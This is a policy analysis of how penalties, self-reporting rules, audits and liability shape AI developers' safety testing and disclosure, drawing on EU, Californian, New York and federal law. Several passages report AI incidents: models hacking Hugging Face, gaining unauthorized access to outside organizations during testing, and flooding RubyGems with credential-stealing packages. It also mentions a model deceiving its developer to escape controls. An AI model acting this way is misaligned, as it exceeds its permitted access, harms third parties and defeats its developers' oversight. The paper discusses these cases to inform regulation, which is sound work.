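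Most of the violations that firms disclosed to the EPA were minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared disclosed violations with those in EPA cases generally and found that a typical disclosure was a failure to file a required report. In Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. Stafford raised the possibility that some were red herrings, disclosed so that inspectors would trust the firm and look elsewhere. The EPA's exclusions could also explain the pattern, since a firm with a serious violation has less to gain by disclosing it.

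Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether firms that report their own violations go on to behave better. They matched 688 facilities that had done so with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, for a total of 19,986 facilities. They counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases than the matched group, and inspectors visited them 17% less often. Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, whose releases fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations did not improve significantly, and inspectors did not visit them any less.

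Matching cannot rule out that a new manager decided both to disclose violations and to maintain the tanks. The facilities also reported their own releases, so a firm that had only learned to reveal less would look like one that had become more careful. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) nevertheless concluded that firms that disclosed had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which justified the lighter supervision.

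The threat of inspection seems to matter as much as the discount. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. Some EPA staff told Toffel and Short that they trusted a firm more after it confessed, but a former agency lawyer said that colleagues tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". A company that expects disclosure to raise suspicion has a reason to keep quiet that a discount on the fine does not remove.

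Many American states went further than the EPA. Some made companies' environmental audits privileged, so that the state could not use them as evidence, and some granted immunity from penalties for violations that an audit uncovered. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) studied about 9,500 facilities that handled large amounts of hazardous waste between 1992 and 2001. Stafford estimated that a typical facility without any such policy had a 21% chance of a violation in a given year. An audit privilege lowered this by three percentage points, even though inspections became less likely. Adding immunity raised it by one point. State policies that only rewarded self-reporting lowered it by four. The federal policy by itself had no significant effect on violations in most regions.

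Her data contain only violations that inspectors found, so part of the fall could be violations that firms disclosed before inspectors found them. But Guerrero and Innes measured pollution instead and reached a similar result. They followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. Protecting audits seems to encourage firms to look for violations, while forgiving whatever the audits find seems to make firms less careful to prevent them.

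An audit privilege has a drawback that these studies do not measure. Neighbors who fall ill may need the audit to prove their case, but they cannot get it if the privilege applies to private plaintiffs as well as the state. A narrower rule could stop the regulator from using a test result to set a fine while still letting people the firm harmed see the result.

The US Justice Department offers its most generous terms to companies that report their own crimes. Under the policy that its criminal division revised in May 2025, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the damage promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company still gives up its profits from the crime and compensates the victims. A company that reports in good faith but fails one of the conditions can expect an agreement without a conviction and up to 75%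 off the fine. A company that doesn't report itself but cooperates later can get at most 50% off. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which has its own leniency program.

The Justice Department's promise of no charges is worth more than the 94% discount that Tarn needed, so it ought to persuade a company to look. But the aggravating circumstances, which include the seriousness of the offence and the harm it did, weaken that promise. The EPA excluded serious harm too. Both policies are understandable, since few voters would accept a pardon for a company that had poisoned a town, but they leave a firm least sure of leniency when it has found something the public most needs to know. The Justice Department's promise also doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a developer's confession to federal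 prosecutors could be used against it in a Florida lawsuit.

### Reports that say too much and disclosures that say too little

Banks that fear a money-laundering fine can close accounts, but they must also report suspicious transactions to the government. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how the size of the fine affects these reports. A bank facing a moderate fine reports only the few very suspicious transactions, but a huge fine leads it to report anything an official might later call suspicious. Reporting every transaction gives the authorities no more information than reporting none. Takáts proposed lower fines and a small fee for each report, so that banks would be more selective.

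American data fit the model. As fines rose in the late 1990s and early 2000s, banks filed many more reports, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. The fall in prosecutions is weak evidence by itself, because prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001. The volume of reports is stronger evidence. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that at the median bank only 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The true share is probably higher, because banks have an interest in calling the reports useless and an investigator may consult a report without telling the bank.

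An AI law that heavily fines late incident reports but doesn't penalize needless ones encourages developers to over-report. There are only a few large developers, so their regulator will never receive millions of reports. But it may have only a dozen engineers to read them, and a developer can report every odd thing its AI agents do. A regulator could reduce the volume by defining serious incidents narrowly and accepting monthly totals for minor ones.

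Studies of shareholder lawsuits conflict on whether legal risk makes companies disclose less. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) followed companies in 827 American class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005, and found that they gave investors less information after being sued. This suggests that lawsuits discourage disclosure, but companies are usually sued after some other disaster, and a company in trouble may have its own reasons for silence.

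Two later studies used changes in the law that did not depend on any one company's performance. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) examined state laws that made it harder to bring derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Companies covered by the laws then issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results, which supports the idea of defensive opacity. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) examined three legal events that changed the risk of class actions and found the opposite. Companies made more forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell, and the change was mainly in forecasts of bad news.

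The two kinds of lawsuit may explain the difference. A typical class action accuses a company of hiding bad news while investors went on buying its shares, so an early warning helps protect the company. In a derivative lawsuit, what the company has published can help shareholders show that its managers did wrong. If this is right, firms disclose more when they are penalized for concealment and less when they are penalized on the basis of what they disclose. Neither study tested that explanation directly, but it agrees with the theory of self-reporting, in which the whole effect depends on whether a firm fares worse by staying silent than by disclosing.

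### Paying someone else to look

The law can require firms that won't look for problems to hire an auditor, but the auditor may also avoid finding them. Duflo and colleagues' 2013 experiment studied this in Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers sent other technicians to measure the same chimneys, they found that 59% did.

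The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the researchers made all the changes together, they could not say how much each contributed. A country with four large developers and a few qualified testing firms could not meaningfully assign auditors at random, but it could still pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests.

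### What is known about AI developers

Nobody has yet measured whether developers' safety documents became vaguer once they were legally enforceable. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, and the state can fine those that don't. Developers choose most of the framework's content, so a company that makes precise promises runs a much greater risk of breaking the law than one that makes vague ones. If the theory above is right, frameworks should drift towards promises too vague to break.

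A few events suggest this without proving it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it said could go beyond legal requirements. Separating the two lets a company keep making ambitious promises that the state cannot enforce. Two months later Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Its executives blamed competition and slow governments, not legal risk.

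The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant that, but developers can see from the exchange that ambiguous wording is useful when someone alleges a breach.

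Developers were also opaque before any of these laws applied. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the document describing the model's safety tests. No law required such a document at the time. On the academic researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the trend because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies that score badly. Haste and rivalry can explain much of this opacity. To attribute it to sanctions, one would have to show that the same company discloses less where the law can punish it, for instance by comparing successive versions of its framework clause by clause.

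Some writers think developers who record less misjudge their own interests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability, because American courts ask whether it acted reasonably and records help to show that it did. The paper cites research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. It also cites Japan's nuclear industry, where the culture before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

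The argument is sound for a developer whose tests went well or that acted on bad results, but not for one that expects bad results and does not want to delay. It is also weaker for AI than for nuclear power, where an operator knows what a good record looks like. When the standard is unsettled, a careful developer's long record gives a plaintiff's expert more decisions to criticize.

A legal duty to test changes a firm's incentives because a missing test is itself a breach, which a regulator can spot without knowing anything about the model. The duty doesn't determine how hard the testers try, so the regulator would still have to specify or repeat some of the tests.

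Whistleblower protection makes concealment riskier. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% elsewhere. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change. SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, but its main protections cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of serious safety incidents. It offers whistleblowers no share of the penalty. An engineer on another team who notices that nobody ran the hacking tests would have to rely on more general laws.

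By itself, this protection could even discourage testing. In the Tarn example, it makes a flaw that Tarn has found and hidden more likely to come to light, but it barely changes the chance that anyone discovers a flaw no one has looked for. Tarn then has a stronger reason to report what it knows and no new reason to find out more. Combined with a duty to test, the protection covers both hidden flaws and skipped tests, because an employee can report that a test never happened.

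The most direct way to weaken the motive for opacity is for the regulator to test models itself. Suppose it had a 50% chance of finding Tarn's flaw whether or not Tarn had looked. Not testing would then cost Tarn an expected $25 million, while testing and reporting would cost $14.5 million with the ordinary 75% discount, so that discount would be enough to make Tarn test and report. Testing by the regulator requires skilled staff and access to the model. Much of that access is currently voluntary, and developers give it to safety institutes that cannot punish them. If the institutes passed their findings to an enforcement agency, the agency would learn more from each test, but some developers would probably stop sending their models.

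## Laws and proposals for AI developers compared

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make developers that sell general-purpose models in the European Union give it access for testing, to fine them, and to keep a model off the market. California has had a law on advanced AI since January, but the state's attorney general can win no more than $1 million for each violation. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies, and Congress is still debating legislation.

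The table compares these laws on the five questions that divide the two approaches. It does the same for three proposals to change who pays when AI causes damage. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's, and the three differ mostly in reporting and audits.

| Regime | Hearing first? | Fault needed? | Rule clear beforehand? | Chance to correct? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
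| EU fine | Yes, in writing | Intent or negligence | Broad duties, plus a detailed voluntary code | Binding commitments can end a case | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU interim ban | Regulation doesn't require it | No, only a first-sight breach and urgency | As above | None stated | Loss of the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in court | Not for most breaches | Developer writes most of the rules | No cure period | $1 million per violation |
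| White House accord | No sanction | No sanction | Standards due in January 2027 | No sanction | None |
| Strict liability for dangerous AI | Yes, in court | No | No set standard of care | No | The harm done |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes, in court | Not in the leading version | Amount hard to foresee | No | Possibly many times the harm |
| Immunity for audited developers | The audit comes first | Depends on the bill | Auditor's standards | Auditor can ask for changes | Reduced or no liability |

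### From a request to a fine in the EU

The Commission's AI Office handles these cases. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if they do not resolve its concerns. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first formal step is usually a request for information. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that ignores a request or answers misleadingly risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules.

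The European Commission can then test the model itself. Its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure, lets it demand access to the source code, the systems that host the model, and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It can ask for every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, so that the developer can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who is not independent.

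The Commission can impose the interim ban before it has opened proceedings. The regulation sets no time limit on the ban and does not require the Commission to hear the developer first. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, and a developer could ask the EU courts to suspend the ban.

The legal basis for the ban is also open to argument. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The power to order an interim ban on prima facie evidence appears in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under articles on evaluation arrangements and fining safeguards. A developer whose only model was banned would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a power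 that the legislators had not granted. The Commission could answer that an interim order only speeds up what Article 93 already allows. A similar question, about who had the power to act, let OpenAI escape its Italian fine.

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply is limited to 50 pages, but a page may hold 4,700 characters, which allows about 40,000 words, and evidence can go in annexes. The time limit is more restrictive, because three weeks is not long to rerun tests on a large model. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies accused of price-fixing can request in EU competition cases.

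The developer can see the file only after it receives the findings. Even then, only its outside lawyers and experts can read most of the documents that the findings do not mention, and they may not show them to the developer. The engineers who built the model, who could most easily spot a mistake, will therefore not see those documents. The right of access also does not cover the internal papers of the Commission or of the scientific panel that advises it, so the developer might never learn of any disagreement within the panel about whether the model was dangerous.

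The fining rules are fault-based because the Commission must find that the developer broke the law intentionally or negligently. The fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take account of the developer's commitments, including those in codes of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This is a fuller review than the dissenting judge in *Menarini* thought the Italian courts had given, though the possibility of a higher fine makes an appeal a little risky.

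The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each formal request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in the Court of Justice. It then has another five years to collect the fine. At the 10% return assumed for Tarn, the hypothetical developer, a fine paid ten years late loses more than 60% of its value. The rules for imposing fines thus protect the developer's right to answer but allow the Commission to act very slowly.

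### What the Commission has done with its powers

On August 24, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes the requests from experience in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but he found the content more complicated than the title suggested. Developers of the riskiest models got extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, which build products on other companies' models.

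In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that AI developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The incidents included the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face and a similar one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

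The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Commission announced no fine or market ban under these powers in its first four months of enforcement.

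The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research activities and both took place during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading.

The duty to report is also unclear. A developer must tell the AI Office about a "serious incident", but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death, serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, and "property" seems to mean physical things. On that reading, a hack that only steals data is not reportable. The Commission's guidelines,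 which don't bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The ban on putting a model on the market would also have had no effect on the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face hack, because that was an internal model OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission has a stronger basis for acting against a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale while the incident was under way.

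Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without staff who can analyze them. The AI Office could end up in the same position as the Gujarat regulator, which had severe powers but whose threat to use them was not credible enough.

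### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws require less. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, all three address catastrophic risks and make the largest developers publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

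Only the attorney general can sue under California's SB 53, and penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Neither law gives injured people a right to sue.

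The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed much higher penalties than the final law, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes, and an amendment in March 2026 brought the law "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment gave developers consistent rules across the two states but removed most of the original bill's deterrent.

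Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of large developers, which will take place every year from 2028. Its value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, since the auditors in Gujarat missed most violations when they were hired by the plants they audited.

SB 53 is stricter about fault than the EU's Act. The attorney general does not have to show that a developer was careless when it failed to publish a framework, report an incident or follow its own promises, and good faith is a defense only for false statements. This is less harsh than it sounds because the developer wrote most of the promises and cannot claim to be surprised by them. SB 53 therefore meets the demand for fair notice better than any other AI law compared here. However, a developer can also write its promises loosely, which is a form of defensive opacity.

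SB 53's reporting duty has larger gaps. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. LawAI points out that two of them, the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is a catastrophe that involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is hard for a developer to judge. An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company will often fit none of these categories. A report also needs to contain little more than a short description, and the law does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a follow-up.

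The governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments. LawAI wants the law to list observable events that developers must report, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The state could also compel records and testimony under LawAI's proposal. These changes would serve both approaches, since an observable trigger is easier to enforce and obey.

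### The complaints against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on an ambiguous sentence. Its September complaints are easier to check. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different precautions for each tier. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

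OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This is a fair point for cyber offense, since OpenAI publicly gave Astra its highest risk rating, "critical", and can hardly have been hiding the danger. But the Midas Project replies that the older document has no assessment for loss of control, a risk the Hugging Face hack had just illustrated.

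OpenAI's answer amounts to treating the framework as a description of what it does, but under SB 53 the framework is a commitment. If the missing tiers are a breach, the attorney general could prove it from the published documents, without showing that anyone was harmed. A court might still decide that an equivalent assessment under another name was enough, or that OpenAI had promised only to assign the tiers, not to publish them.

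The maximum penalty would be tiny, at $3 million if each of the three releases were one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier were a separate violation. The Midas Project cannot sue. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older statutes, which suggests that he did not find SB 53 sufficient.

### An accord in Washington and bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum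 standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

The accord's greatest advantage is speed. It will put auditors into six companies within about three months, while Illinois's audits do not start until 2028. The objection is that a voluntary accord carries no penalty, so a company that finds an audit inconvenient can leave. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but its recent record with AI companies does not suggest that it would be eager to do so.

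Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act five days before the accord. The act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

Other federal politicians have put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of advanced AI, even as state legislators converge on published safety frameworks.

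A federal law that pre-empted (displaced) state laws could help developers know the rules in advance by giving them one set to read. Whether it would weaken sanctions depends on what replaced the state laws. The Schatz-Warner penalties would be stronger than California's, but a federal statute that only repeated the accord would leave nothing to enforce.

### What the ceilings are worth

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum penalty of 3% is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue. The table compares the maximum penalties for that developer and for one with $1 billion in revenue.

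| Maximum penalty | Amount for the larger firm | Share of $50 billion | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 3% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| Schatz-Warner bill, one violation for 60 days | $15 million | 0.03% | 1.5% |

Tarn stood to gain $40 million by skipping its hacking tests. No single penalty under the state laws could deter that, even if the authorities caught every offender, because each is smaller than the gain. The federal bill's penalty would exceed $40 million only after 160 days. The EU's maximum fine for the larger firm would deter the violation if the violation raised the chance of paying the fine by a little under three percentage points.

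But a firm of that size would probably gain far more than $40 million from an early release. It earns about $137 million a day, so a 20% chance of paying the EU's maximum would mean an expected penalty of $300 million, or a little over two days' revenue. Skipping six weeks of tests to beat a rival could easily be worth that much.

The EU's 3% ceiling is also lower than it looks for a fast-growing company, because it applies to turnover in the previous financial year. A developer that earned $20 billion last year and will earn $50 billion this year faces a maximum fine of $600 million, or 1.2% of this year's revenue.

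Small developers, by contrast, risk fines that are too large for their revenue. The EU maximum is €15 million for any developer with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €10 million in annual sales could be fined one and a half times its revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which makes the maximum unlikely for a start-up, but the Commission itself judges what is proportionate. SB 53's penalties do not apply to small firms.

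The state penalties may still be useful despite this comparison. American paper mills reacted strongly to small fines, and developers might likewise learn from a first penalty under SB 53 how strict the state is. Customers would learn something from it too. But the mills faced a regulator that could fine them every month, while an AI developer releases a major model only a few times a year.

### Making developers pay for the damage

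Under civil liability, an injured person can sue a developer for compensation without a regulator's involvement, whether or not the developer broke a safety rule. Most American claims require proof that the defendant was careless or the product defective. But for activities that courts call abnormally dangerous, such as blasting, whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way.

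The strongest argument for this approach, as for strict liability in regulation, is that nobody has to decide how much care was enough. The developer, who knows most about the model, has to weigh the cost of another week of hacking tests against the damage they might prevent. It still has a reason to be careful, as long as more care leads to fewer accidents. It also has to consider the remaining danger when deciding whether to release the model at all, which it could ignore if it paid only for carelessness.

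The main objection to strict liability is that the developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. A model that helps thousands of doctors and occasionally misleads one may be worth having but still lose money for its developer. American courts would also struggle to classify AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. They usually ask whether the activity stays highly dangerous when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Agents built to attack computer systems would fit the category much better.

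The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes producers pay for death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by a defect. Claimants have to prove the defect but not that the producer was careless. If the producer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

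Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, so Weil proposes charging the developer for it early, when something smaller goes wrong in a similar way.

Suppose the developer Tarn is worth $1 billion, and releasing its model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. Tarn could pay only $1 billion, leaving $99 billion unpaid. The expected unpaid damage is one thousandth of that, or $99 million, and ordinary liability gives Tarn no reason to take it into account. Suppose there is also a one-in-two chance that the model breaks into a single company and does $2 million of damage. If the court would add $198 million in punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) in that case, Tarn's expected bill at release rises by the missing $99 million.

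This method makes Tarn pay for the risk of ruin while it still has the money, but it works only if warnings are fairly likely. If the smaller break-in had a one-in-ten chance, the award would have to be $990 million, nearly everything Tarn has, and the deterrence trap would return. Weil therefore also wants developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance.

The main objection is both legal and practical. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and $198 million is 99 times $2 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it forbade juries to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. However, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court let a $10 million punitive award stand beside $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done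 much more damage. Even so, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and Tarn could not know the jury's estimate until the verdict.

Near-miss damages would also discourage near-miss reporting. LawAI wants developers to tell regulators when something almost went badly wrong, but a developer that expects a $198 million award after a small incident has a strong reason to settle privately with the victim and tell nobody. To have both damages and reporting, a legislature would need to make developers pay more for hidden near misses than for reported ones, as it would for any other flaw.

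### Immunity in exchange for audits

A third group of proposals would reduce liability for developers that let outsiders check them. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill.

There are good arguments for the idea. Developers would know before release what they must do to meet the standard, which they can't know when the standard is unclear. A specialist body can revise its tests in weeks, while a legislature takes years. Developers would also have a reason to show their records to somebody instead of having their lawyers keep them private.

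An auditor that competes for clients has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were. Immunity would make this worse, because a lax certificate would also block claims by people the model injured. A certified developer would also gain little by being safer than the certificate required.

A narrower approach protects developers when they report an incident but leaves them liable for the harm. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further, toward a safe harbor like the one in aviation. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run program within ten days generally avoid the penalty, although the finding against them can stand, and accidents and crimes do not qualify. A similar rule for AI could spare a developer the fine for a break-in it reported while still letting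 the company that was broken into recover its losses.

### Speed and fairness in practice

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms, is the best guide to how fast it will fine AI developers, because the procedure is similar. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024, and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025. If it opens cases against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter and keeps the same pace, it will decide on a fine around the end of 2028, and an appeal would come after that. The fining rules are slow, but they give a developer more protection before it pays than the other regimes compared here, even without an oral hearing.

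The interim ban is the only strong sanction in these laws that can be imposed quickly. Its fairness depends on what the Commission does in the days before ordering a ban and how soon a court reviews the order, and nobody will know either until the Commission uses this power.

California's law is fair and should be reasonably quick to apply when a document is missing, because there is little to prove. But its sanction is too small for its fairness or speed to make much difference to a rich developer. The accord is even quicker to apply but has no sanction.

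The Schatz-Warner bill's daily penalties can make it expensive to contest a rule in good faith. A developer that does not change its conduct during the case faces a penalty that grows by $250,000 a day, reaching $182.5 million after two years. A small firm with a good argument might give in. A court could avoid this by stopping the penalty from growing while it hears a serious defense.

Punitive damages for near misses would be slow and procedurally unfair to the developer, because the trial would come years after the incident and the amount would rest on an estimate that nobody had published beforehand. Supporters would say that these flaws matter less than who bears the risk until then, which under present law is mostly the public.

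## Two cases: the Pentagon and Anthropic, California and OpenAI

In February 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic in a single afternoon and wrote its risk analysis the following week. California sued OpenAI in November, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed a hacking incident, and has not yet won any order against the company. The Anthropic case is difficult for people who favor quick sanctions, and the OpenAI case is difficult for people who want a thorough investigation first.

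### What the government ordered against Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

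In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

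The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies dropped Claude the same day. On March 4, Anthropic received the formal notice, which relied on two statutes.

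| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
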